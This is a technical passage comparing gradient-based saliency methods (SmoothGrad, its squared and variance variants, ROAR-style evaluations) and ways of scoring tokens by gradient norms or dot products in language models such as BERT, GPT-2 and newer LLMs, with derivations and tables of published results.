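Derivatives can change sharply between images that look identical, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this causes much of the visual noise in saliency maps. Their method, SmoothGrad, makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the gradients:

$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

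The maps looked best with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and changed little with more than 50 copies.

This formula averages signed derivatives, so positive and negative values cancel before one can take absolute values of the result. Two variants prevent this. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging. VarGrad, defined in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), takes the variance of the derivatives over the noisy copies.

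A short calculation connects the three. Let $g$ be the derivative for one input value in a randomly chosen noisy copy, and let $\mu = \mathbb{E}[g]$ be its average. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(g) = \mathbb{E}[(g - \mu)^2] = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - 2\mu\,\mathbb{E}[g] + \mu^2 = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mu^2$$

and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

The SmoothGrad-Squared value is the square of the SmoothGrad value plus the VarGrad value. Three greyscale pixels show how differently the methods can rank the same derivatives:

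| Pixel | Derivatives in four copies | Mean | Mean absolute value | Mean square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3, −3, +3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| B | +1, +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | +3, +3, +3, +3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B above A, and SmoothGrad-Squared ranks them the other way round. But SmoothGrad-Squared can't distinguish A, whose effect keeps reversing, from C, whose effect is strong and steady. VarGrad gives C zero. Every derivative in a linear classifier is constant, so its VarGrad map would be black everywhere, whatever the weights.

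In real networks, pixels often behave like pixel A. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) report that for many images the mean derivative seems to be much smaller than the mean square would suggest, so SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad give similar maps. By the identity above, a SmoothGrad-Squared map of such an image mostly shows how much each derivative fluctuates.

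*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) argues against the common practice of discarding negative derivatives or letting them cancel positive ones. Its method adds up the absolute derivatives from several modified copies of an image, so negative derivatives count as well as positive ones, and multiplies the result by a guide calculated from their variance.

### The slope of a smoothed score

The signed average has a simple meaning that the other two averages lack. Define a smoothed score by averaging the class score itself over the noise:

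$$\tilde{S}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[S(x + \varepsilon)]$$

Under mild conditions, one can differentiate inside the average, which gives

$$\nabla \tilde{S}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[\nabla S(x + \varepsilon)]$$

With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad is therefore the gradient of the smoothed score. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses this identity to explain what happens when one averages absolute values instead, and concludes that the result isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. For example, if $S(x) = |x|$, half of the noisy copies of $x = 0$ have derivative +1 and half have −1. The signed average is 0, which is the slope of the smoothed score at its minimum, $x = 0$. The average of the absolute values is 1, which is not the slope there. The survey's conclusion is true in general, but a linear score with only positive weights is an exception, because its derivatives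 are all positive and taking absolute values doesn't change them.

Whether the signed average or the mean square is better depends on the size of the pixel change of interest. Suppose the score rises at a rate of 3 as pixel A brightens by 0.01, falls at the same rate over the next 0.01, and keeps alternating. However much A changes, the score never moves by more than 0.03, whereas brightening pixel B by 0.1 raises it by 0.1. B therefore matters more for noticeable changes, and the signed average ranks it higher. The mean square measures how strongly the score reacts to tiny changes at images near the original, and it ranks A higher.

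The ball example explains only part of the cancellation in SmoothGrad, because all the noisy copies show the same ball on the same background. The derivative's sign flips only where the contrast is so faint that noise can reverse it. For the score $|b - a|$ with a noise level of 0.15, the average derivative with respect to $b$ is 0.98 if the ball is 0.5 brighter than the background, but only 0.36 if it is 0.1 brighter. The mean squared derivative is 1 in both cases. Squaring before averaging therefore preserves both faint edges and rapid fluctuations that have no lasting effect.

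Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, analysed both SmoothGrad and VarGrad with Taylor series. For a single input with derivative $g$ at the original image, the first few terms are

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x + \varepsilon)] \approx g + \tfrac{1}{2} g'' \sigma^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(g(x + \varepsilon)) \approx (g')^2 \sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} (g'')^2 \sigma^4$$

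The average contains the original derivative $g$, but the variance contains only the rates at which $g$ changes. Seo and colleagues conclude that VarGrad is independent of the gradient at the image, which agrees with the black map for a linear classifier.

Their other conclusion, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, is mistaken. They looked for a separate smoothing term in the series and found only higher derivatives, but those higher derivatives do the smoothing. If $g(x) = \cos(kx)$, for example, then $g'' = -k^2 g$, and the full series adds up to

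$$\mathbb{E}[g(x + \varepsilon)] = e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2} \cos(kx)$$

The faster the derivative oscillates, the more the average shrinks it. Seo and colleagues did not test their series numerically and considered it intractable to compute. The series doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, whose gradient is constant except where it jumps. In those networks, all the variance comes from ReLUs that the noise switches on or off.

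### Removing pixels and retraining the network

To test whether a ranking of pixels identifies the informative ones, Hooker and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked pixels, trained new networks on the altered images, and measured how far accuracy fell. Without retraining, a network might fail on the altered images just because it had never seen any like them. They called the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

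The test has four steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and use it to rank the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means that the ranking put more of the useful pixels at the top.

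They checked the design on artificial data with 16 inputs, only 4 of them informative. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative inputs first, lowered accuracy quickly. With retraining, that ranking left accuracy level until all the uninformative inputs, 75% of the total, were gone.

On ImageNet, removing a random 90% of pixels cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to about 0.5%, but new networks trained on the altered images reached 63.53%. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so similar that a scattered tenth of them is enough to classify most images correctly.

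Hooker and colleagues ran the test on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They also ran the opposite test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest, so higher accuracy is better. The table shows accuracy in percent when 10% of the pixels remain. Accuracy on unaltered images was 66.65% for Birdsnap and 84.54% for Food 101.

| Ranking | Birdsnap, top 90% removed | Birdsnap, top 10% kept | Food 101, top 90% removed | Food 101, top 10% kept |
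|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.12 | 37.24 | 68.37 | 68.13 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 44.81 | 69.58 | 69.08 |
| Gradient, signed | 56.08 | 57.51 | 78.36 | 78.82 |
| SmoothGrad, signed | 65.02 | 64.64 | 83.14 | 83.30 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 55.32 | 8.34 | 73.05 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 55.03 | 15.69 | 74.24 |

In the removal test, the signed gradient did worse than a random ranking and signed SmoothGrad did worse still, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which prevent cancellation, did far better. The same was true on ImageNet, where accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels was 63.53% for a random ranking, 66.75% for the signed gradient and higher still for signed SmoothGrad, but 11.09% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 10.41% for VarGrad.

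Discarding the sign alone explains little of this improvement. Squaring the gradient of a single image ranks the pixels in the same order as taking its absolute value, and Hooker and colleagues found that this ranking only slightly outperformed a random one. The large gain came from averaging squared derivatives over 15 noisy copies of the image. Hooker and colleagues left the reason for future work, but noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while other methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

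That observation suggests that part of the advantage may come from removing pixels in large connected regions. A new network can often guess a scattered missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't recover an object that is missing completely. The results for keeping pixels support this explanation, because the squared methods had no such lead there. On ImageNet, keeping the 10% of pixels that VarGrad ranked highest gave an accuracy of 53.38%, ten points less than keeping a random 10%.

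Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge a more basic limit of the test. The new networks differ from the one that produced the map, and may learn to use pixels that it ignored. ROAR therefore measures information about the class in the dataset at least as much as the original network's behaviour.

### Is a signed ranking a fair rival?

The removal test is unfair to signed rankings because they put pixels with strongly negative derivatives last, below pixels that have no effect. Removing the top 90% of a signed ranking leaves the 10% of pixels with the most negative derivatives. If those pixels are as informative as the ones with the most positive derivatives, accuracy will stay high even though the gradient correctly identifies the informative pixels.

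The table suggests that this is what happened. With the signed gradient on Birdsnap, the most positive 10% of pixels gave 57.51% accuracy and the most negative 10% gave 56.08%. On Food 101 the figures were 78.82% and 78.36%. The two ends of the ranking were about equally informative, and both were much better than random pixels. The same was true of SmoothGrad, with higher accuracy at both ends.

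These results support Hooker and colleagues' view that magnitude may matter more than direction, but not the conclusion that gradients are worse than random guesses at finding informative pixels. A fairer comparison for SmoothGrad-Squared would be the absolute value of the signed average, which also ranks strongly negative pixels near the top.

In a test without retraining, the direction of each replacement matters too. Replacing a pixel of value $x$ with $r$ lowers the score by about $g\,(x - r)$, where $g$ is the pixel's derivative. If a pixel with a derivative of −5 is 0.6 darker than its replacement, replacing it lowers the score by about 3, but a signed ranking puts it last. If the same pixel is 0.6 lighter than its replacement, replacing it raises the score by about 3, but a ranking by magnitude puts it first. Neither ranking is right in general because both ignore the replacement colour.

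A test in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) comes closer to a fair comparison. It ranks each input value by $\mathrm{sgn}(x_i)\, g_i$, the derivative multiplied by the sign of the value. If zero stands for the average colour, this score is positive when a light pixel has a positive derivative or a dark pixel has a negative one. The paper evaluated the ranking with DiffROAR, which retrains networks on images that keep only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked pixels. For ordinary ResNet-18 networks, the signed ranking did better than absolute gradients when the images kept less than half of their pixels, so the derivative's sign is useful when combined with the sign of the pixel's value.

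Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another problem with ROAR, which is that the positions of the replaced pixels can themselves reveal the class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map marks the object, the test replaces it with a grey patch, and the new network learns to answer from the position of the patch. Accuracy stays high, so the test wrongly gives the map a poor score.

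To see how much this matters, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 using only black-and-white masks of the removed pixels. For one version of SmoothGrad, the masks alone gave almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for the complete images. Such leakage could account for much of the reason accuracy stayed high with signed SmoothGrad on Birdsnap and Food 101.

They therefore replaced each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little noise, which makes the removed positions hard to recognise. With a fixed replacement colour, eight methods had ranked differently depending on whether the most or least important pixels were removed first, and the two rankings had an average correlation of −0.01. The new replacement raised this rank correlation to 0.61.

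The new procedure also changed which methods did best. Four of the eight methods started from Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a reference input and the image and multiplies the result by the difference between the two. The signed SmoothGrad version now came first, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, the squared version and the variance version. The order was the same regardless of which pixels were removed first.

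This reverses the ROAR result, but it doesn't show that one should keep the signs of plain gradients, which Rong and colleagues did not test. Integrated Gradients estimates contributions, so its signs show whether a feature counts for or against a class, which the sign of a derivative does not. Squaring removes that distinction. For guided backpropagation, the other method they started from, the squared version was among the best.

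### A spectral argument for squares

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* tries to explain mathematically why squares work better. The paper treats the log-probability of a class as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Frequency here means how fast the output oscillates as a pixel's value changes, not how patterns repeat across the image. Differentiating a wave multiplies its amplitude by its frequency, so a gradient emphasises fast oscillations, while averaging over noise damps them. SmoothGrad therefore mostly shows waves in a middle band of frequencies, which depends on the noise level.

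The waves can also cancel one another. Consider the score

$$S(x) = \sin x - \tfrac{1}{2} \sin 4x$$

At $x = 0$, its average derivative with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = e^{-\sigma^2/2} - 2e^{-8\sigma^2}$$

Without noise this is −1, and at $\sigma = 1$ it is about 0.61. Near $\sigma = 0.30$ it is zero, so the pixel would vanish from a SmoothGrad map, even though the mean square at that noise level is about 1.07. The paper points out that if the average changes sign as the noise level changes, it must pass through zero somewhere in between, and may then give a poor ranking. It also notes that with symmetric noise, any part of the score that is the same on both sides of the original value, like the valley of $|x|$ at zero, contributes nothing to the signed average.

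For squares, the paper derives a formula in which all contributions are non-negative:

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = 4\pi^2 \int \|\omega\|^2\, \mathcal{S}_f(\omega)\, \mathcal{S}_{\sqrt{p}}(\omega)\, d\omega$$

Here $\omega$ is the frequency, $\mathcal{S}_f$ describes how strongly each frequency occurs in the model's output, and $\mathcal{S}_{\sqrt{p}}$ describes the damping due to noise. According to this formula, strong noise should almost eliminate the contribution of a fast wave. A single wave, $S(x) = \sin(kx)$, shows that it does not. At $x = 0$, the exact result is

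$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \frac{k^2}{2}\left(1 + e^{-2k^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which approaches $k^2/2$ as the noise grows, not zero. The error arises where the derivation treats an average of squared derivatives as if it were the total energy of a blurred derivative. The derivation also assumes that the network responds linearly to a mixture of images, which the paper itself calls a strong assumption.

The claim that SmoothGrad-Squared selects a band of frequencies is therefore not established. We can conclude only that squares cannot cancel, which already follows from the identity for the mean square.

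The paper also tests squares on ImageNet with a deletion score. The test removes pixels one at a time, starting with the most important, and measures the area under the curve of the network's output. Lower is better, and there is no retraining. Squaring improved all three gradient methods:

| Method | Signed | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.179 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, without multiplying by the input | 0.182 | 0.168 |
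| Integrated Gradients, as usually defined | 0.204 | 0.187 |

The improvements are statistically significant but much smaller than those in ROAR. The paper also put the signed methods at an odd disadvantage by reversing their rankings and removing the pixels with the most negative values first. It justifies the reversal by a minus sign in its formula for the average gradient, but that sign comes from multiplying two imaginary numbers on one side of the equation and doesn't change the value or order of the averages on the other. If the replacement made a pixel darker, removing pixels with negative derivatives first would tend to raise the score rather than lower it. The table therefore shows that squares beat this signed ranking, but not that they beat every reasonable one.

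### Averages over many photographs

Cancellation is most damaging in a single map for a whole dataset, since the signed derivatives for light and dark balls cancel out if there are equally many of each. A common remedy is to average the squared derivative for each input value, $\mathbb{E}[g_i^2]$, over all images. The resulting map still shows the ball, but not whether it is lighter or darker than the background.

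Koyamada, Koyama and colleagues (2014), in *Principal Sensitivity Analysis*, found a way to avoid cancellation while keeping part of the information in the signs. Instead of asking how sensitive the output is to each pixel separately, they asked which combined change to all pixels affects it most. For a change in the direction $v$, a list with one number per pixel, the mean squared sensitivity is

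$$s(v) = \mathbb{E}[(v \cdot \nabla f)^2] = v^\top K v, \qquad K = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top]$$

The matrix $K$ has one row and one column per pixel, and its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\mathbb{E}[g_i g_j]$. The diagonal entries are the mean squared sensitivities. The off-diagonal entries show whether two derivatives tend to have the same sign. If both derivatives change sign from one image to the next, their product stays the same, so averaging does not erase the relation between them.

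Among vectors $v$ of length 1, $s(v)$ is largest when $v$ is the leading eigenvector of $K$, the direction that $K$ stretches the most. Koyamada and colleagues call this eigenvector the principal sensitivity map. The calculation is principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation in data, applied to gradients without first subtracting their average.

The ball example has only two inputs. The gradient with respect to ball and background is (1, −1) in half of the photographs and (−1, 1) in the other half, so its average is (0, 0). Compare this with a classifier whose gradients are (1, 1) in half of the photographs and (−1, −1) in the other half, which means that its score depends on total brightness and not on contrast:

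| Classifier | Average gradient | $K$ | Principal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on contrast | (0, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Depends on total brightness | (0, 0) | $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | (0.71, 0.71) |

Both classifiers have the same mean squares on the diagonal, but their principal maps differ. Only the relative signs within a map are meaningful, because $-v$ gives the same sensitivity as $v$. The map can show that ball and background have opposite effects, but not which should become lighter in a given photograph.

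Koyamada and colleagues first tested the method on artificial digits of 28 × 28 pixels. They drew one fixed template for each digit, flipped each pixel with a probability of 20% and added further noise. Their network misclassified only 0.36% of the test images. The mean squared sensitivities showed that the network relied on the digits' line segments rather than the area around them. The principal map also gave opposite signs to segments that must be present in a digit and segments that must be absent. In the map for "1", for example, the two segments on the right had one sign and all the others had the opposite sign.

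Eigenvectors beyond the first can show how the network tells particular digits apart. When the network distinguished 9 from 4, its output was more sensitive to the third eigenvector for "9" than to the first. The third was especially strong at the top segment, the only difference between the two templates. About ten of the 784 possible eigenvectors accounted for most of the sensitivity in such comparisons between two digits.

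The method worked less well on MNIST's real handwritten digits. Their position and slant vary, so the same pixel can be part of a stroke in one image and background in another. Both the principal map and the mean squares still showed that the outer edge of the image hardly matters, but the maps were harder to interpret. Koyamada and colleagues suggest aligning the images first, as brain researchers do with scans, though they note that this is difficult when each class needs its own template. Aligning ordinary photographs would be harder still, because an object can appear anywhere and at any size.

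## Norms over word vectors in language models

For a colour image, one can avoid choosing a norm by drawing separate maps for red, green and blue, but this doesn't work for text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers learned in training. BERT, which Google released in 2018, uses 768 numbers per token. No single number has its own meaning, as "red" does, so 768 separate maps of a sentence would be useless. To show which words mattered, one has to reduce each token's 768 derivatives to a single number.

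The choice of norm can matter much more for word vectors than for colour, because the ℓ1 norm can be up to about 28 times the ℓ2 norm with 768 coordinates, compared with 1.73 times for three colour channels.

### Four ways to score a token

Let $g$ be the derivatives of the score with respect to a token's vector $x$. Besides the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, the usual choices are the signed mean and the dot product with the word vector:

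$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j g_j, \qquad g \cdot x = \sum_j g_j x_j$$

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite earlier work on text that used each of the four rules. Three tokens with only four coordinates show how differently they can behave:

| Token | Derivatives | Word vector | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Signed mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3, 3, −3) | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
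| B | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (3, −3, 3, −3) | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | 12 | 6 | 0 | −6 |

The dot product $g \cdot x$ is the text version of multiplying the gradient by the input. To first order, replacing a token's vector with zeros lowers the score by $g \cdot x$, so A raises the score and C lowers it. The norms can't distinguish A from C.

The signed mean of the gradient describes how the output changes when all the coordinates of a word vector rise by the same amount, and no change of wording corresponds to that. If the network's next layer computes weighted sums, one could flip the sign of one coordinate in every word vector and of the weights that multiply it. The outputs, both norms and the dot product would stay the same, but the signed mean would change.

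The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms usually rank tokens in much the same way, although the ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 can be up to 28 times larger for one token than for another. That extreme occurs when one token's derivatives all have the same size and the other token has only one nonzero derivative. If each token's 768 derivatives instead follow a bell curve around zero, the ℓ1 norm is about $\sqrt{2 \cdot 768/\pi} \approx 22$ times the ℓ2 norm for every token, give or take about 1%, and a common factor doesn't affect the ranking.

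### A test with planted tokens

Bastings and colleagues wanted to know which rule would help a developer find a shortcut, a superficial cue that a classifier relies on instead of the meaning of the text. They planted shortcuts themselves, so that they knew the right answer. They used three datasets with two classes each: SST2 (short film reviews of about 20 tokens), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and Toxicity (Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic). They added made-up tokens to copies of some examples and set the label according to one of three rules:

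- **Single token.** The token #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- **Token in context.** #0 or #1 determines the class only if a third special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are present, and the one that comes first determines the class.

The altered examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two rules with more than one token, Bastings and colleagues also inserted single special tokens into ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token would not be enough to predict the class.

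They then checked that the classifiers relied on the shortcuts. Models trained on the mixed data correctly classified at least 99.7% of test examples containing a shortcut, while models trained on the original data got 50%, the chance level. The planted shortcuts lowered accuracy on ordinary test examples by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

The table gives the precision of each rule, which is the share of the top one or two ranked tokens that were shortcut tokens. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time.

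| Data and shortcut | BERT, ℓ2 | BERT, signed mean | BERT, dot product | LSTM, ℓ2 | LSTM, signed mean | LSTM, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| SST2, context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| SST2, ordered | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| IMDB, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
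| IMDB, ordered | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

For BERT, the ℓ2 norm found nearly all the planted tokens, while both signed rules missed more than half on average. For the LSTM, the dot product was perfect on single tokens and beat the ℓ2 norm in all but one of the two-token tests. The norm's precision in the two-token tests was about 0.5, so it typically found one of the two tokens. The other could rank much lower; in the Toxicity test with context, finding both meant going 26 places down the list on average. The ℓ1 norm gave the same results as ℓ2 for BERT and nearly the same for the LSTM, with the largest gap on single tokens in Toxicity (0.29 against 0.37).

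Bastings and colleagues recommend the ℓ2 norm for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT, and they point out that other researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. The norm did better overall on BERT than LIME, which deletes or masks random words and fits a linear model to the results. However, the test measures only whether a method locates the shortcut, and every test example contains one that determines its label, so a method gets no credit for distinguishing evidence for a class from evidence against it. The results also come from a single training run of each model.

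### Why the signed rules failed on BERT

The signed mean averages coordinates whose signs are arbitrary, so its failure doesn't show that signs are useless in text. The dot product is a fairer comparison, and whether it beats the norm depends on the network. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy than the LSTM's because of its residual connections, which carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged. This could explain why the norms do well on BERT, but not why the dot product does badly.

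BERT's use of layer normalisation may also explain why both signed rules fail. After adding position information to each token's vector, BERT subtracts the mean of the vector's 768 coordinates from each coordinate and divides by their standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every coordinate before this step doesn't change the result, so the derivatives with respect to those coordinates must sum to zero, and their signed mean contains only rounding error.

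The scores fit this explanation. If the planted token has by far the largest derivatives, it probably also has the largest rounding error, with a random sign. It would then rank at the top about half the time and near the bottom otherwise. For single tokens in Toxicity, the signed mean had a precision of 0.41 but an average rank of 48. The signed mean's scores on BERT also changed slightly when Bastings and colleagues differentiated the probability instead of the class score. In a network with a single sigmoid output, the two gradients differ only by a positive factor, so without rounding error they would rank the tokens identically.

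The normalisation divides by the standard deviation, so scaling the whole vector does not change the result. The dot product $g \cdot x$ of the gradient and the vector measures the effect of this scaling, so it is practically zero for every token when $x$ is the complete vector that enters the normalisation. It can be nonzero when $x$ is only the word's part of that vector, without the position.

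One result suggests that the first case applies. Bastings and colleagues also averaged the gradient over 100 or 1,000 points between a zero vector and the real one, and for BERT this gave the same precision as the single gradient in all nine tests. We would expect this if stretching the vector has no effect, because the gradients at all these points are then proportional to each other. The dot product's low scores on BERT may therefore reflect where in the network it was computed, and it might do better if computed after the normalisation.

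### Masking words in ordinary text

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) compared two ways of reducing each token's values to a single number, taking either their average or their ℓ2 norm. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a small convolutional network, without planting anything in the data, on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another (e-SNLI), judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets.

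Multiplying each derivative by the matching coordinate of the word vector and averaging the products gives the dot product divided by the number of coordinates, which ranks words in the same order as the dot product. The alternative was the ℓ2 norm of the products, $\sqrt{\sum_j (g_j x_j)^2}$. The norm had a higher overall score than the average in all nine combinations of network and task, for example 0.796 against 0.364 for BERT on e-SNLI. The overall score averages five properties, including agreement with words that people had highlighted, and an explanation can be faithful without such agreement.

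One of the five measures faithfulness more directly. It masks more and more tokens, starting with those ranked highest, and takes the area under the curve of the network's performance. Lower is better:

| Network and task | Dot product | ℓ2 of the products | ℓ2 of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 56.98 | 37.05 | 38.01 |
| BERT, film reviews | 64.47 | 50.22 | 49.05 |
| BERT, tweets | 55.52 | 37.04 | 39.29 |
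| LSTM, e-SNLI | 49.52 | 37.95 | 38.26 |
| LSTM, film reviews | 43.57 | 36.03 | 36.22 |
| LSTM, tweets | 48.71 | 36.75 | 37.23 |

This agrees with the planted tokens for BERT but contradicts them for the LSTM. One possible reason is that this test replaces a word vector $x$ with the vector $m$ of a mask token, whereas the dot product estimates the effect of replacing it with zeros. To first order, inserting $m$ changes the score by $g \cdot (m - x)$, so the dot product leaves out the term $g \cdot m$, which can differ from token to token.

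Averaging may have done badly because positive and negative products cancel. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that it smooths out differences among so many values, but this is less likely, since dividing by the number of coordinates can't change a ranking. For plain gradients, averaging was almost as good as the ℓ2 norm, probably because the software took absolute values first, as Captum's saliency function does by default. The average is then the ℓ1 norm divided by a constant.

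This ambiguity affected later work. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues cited the 2020 study when they chose the mean in 2021, and then found planted single tokens in SST2 only 12–13% of the time.

### Why this word and not another

A language model chooses each new token from tens of thousands of candidates. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary explanation mostly highlights "from", because that word calls for a verb ending in "-ing". It doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying".

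Their contrastive gradient norm compares the chosen token $t$ with a named alternative $f$:

$$\left\| \nabla_{x_i} \left( S_t - S_f \right) \right\|_1$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th token. As with image classes, taking the difference removes anything that raises both scores equally. The contrastive dot product uses the same difference of scores, and when the score for "crying" is subtracted from the score for "barking", it highlights "dog".

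They tested the rules on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", for instance, "sketch" requires "doesn't" and not "don't". A rule scores 1 if it ranks the deciding word first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and so on. These are the averages over eleven grammatical patterns:

| Rule | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.57 | 0.57 |
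| ℓ1 norm | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive ℓ1 norm | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Dot product | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Contrastive dot product | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive erasure | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Erasure replaces a token's vector with zeros and runs the model again. The contrastive norm did only slightly better than a random order. It did worse than the contrastive dot product on GPT-2 but better on GPT-Neo, a similar open model.

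The effect of contrast varied widely between grammatical patterns, which the averages obscure. When a pronoun had to match the gender of an earlier name, contrast raised the norm's score on GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.81. When a noun had to match the word just before it, as in "these children", contrast lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.41. The plain dot product scored 0.98 on that pattern, but it tends to highlight the preceding word anyway.

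Yin and Neubig left the norms out of a user study, partly because norms don't show direction. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 would choose. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with the dot product and 65.6% with its contrastive version.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, repeated the grammar test with GPT-2 and the OPT and BLOOM model families. Their own method, which tracks how much each token adds to the score at every layer, matched the deciding words better than either gradient rule. They dropped one of the original measures, the sum of the deciding words' scores, because it favours norms, which are never negative. All these tests assume that a model uses the word that decides the correct grammar, but it may have learned to rely on something else.

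### Tests on larger language models

BERT and GPT-2 are small and old by current standards. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) tested gradient norms on six newer models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The test zeroed the vectors of the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. The average fall was 0.78 to 1.78 when tokens were ranked by the ℓ2 norm of the gradient and 0.18 to 0.42 when they were chosen at random, so the norm identifies words that matter in these models.

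The comparison with "Input × Gradient" doesn't test the effect of the sign, because it uses the ℓ2 norm of the products rather than the dot product. Each norm did better in six of the twelve comparisons. The plain gradient norm was better on LLaMA and worse on Qwen, and on Gemma the result depended on the task.

The choice of replacement vector mattered a great deal for some models. When Gemma-3 1B predicted the last word of a passage, inserting zeros gave a fall of 1.64 for tokens chosen by the norm and 0.42 for random tokens. When Liu and colleagues inserted a padding token's vector instead, the falls were 0.80 and 0.63. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method's score can also improve simply because the altered text retains more information.

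*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) compares the ℓ1 norm, as a baseline, with a method that learns how much weight to give each of a model's attention heads, the parts that pass information between tokens. On three models with up to 8 billion parameters, the method consistently predicted the effect of removing text better than the norm did. One of the paper's two measures adds up the scores of the remaining passages to predict the probability of the model's answer. A norm is at a disadvantage on this measure because it can never indicate that removing a passage would make the answer more likely.

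*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) is closer to the planted-token test. It made actors' names in film reviews predict the label and found that a method based on attention heads separated these names from other words better than the attribution methods tested.

The dot product is also still used. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by the words they rely on, uses it by default because it needs only one forward and one backward pass and is easy to analyse mathematically. Neither reason shows that it is more faithful than a norm.

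Yang, Alrabah and colleagues (2026), in *GBC*, indirectly compared the ℓ1 norm and the dot product on much larger models. They built a system of several language-model agents that handles requests for hotels, trains and restaurants. They used gradients to identify which agent's output had most influenced a later one, and another language model used this information to rewrite the agents' instructions. They then measured how often the system recorded all of the user's wishes correctly.

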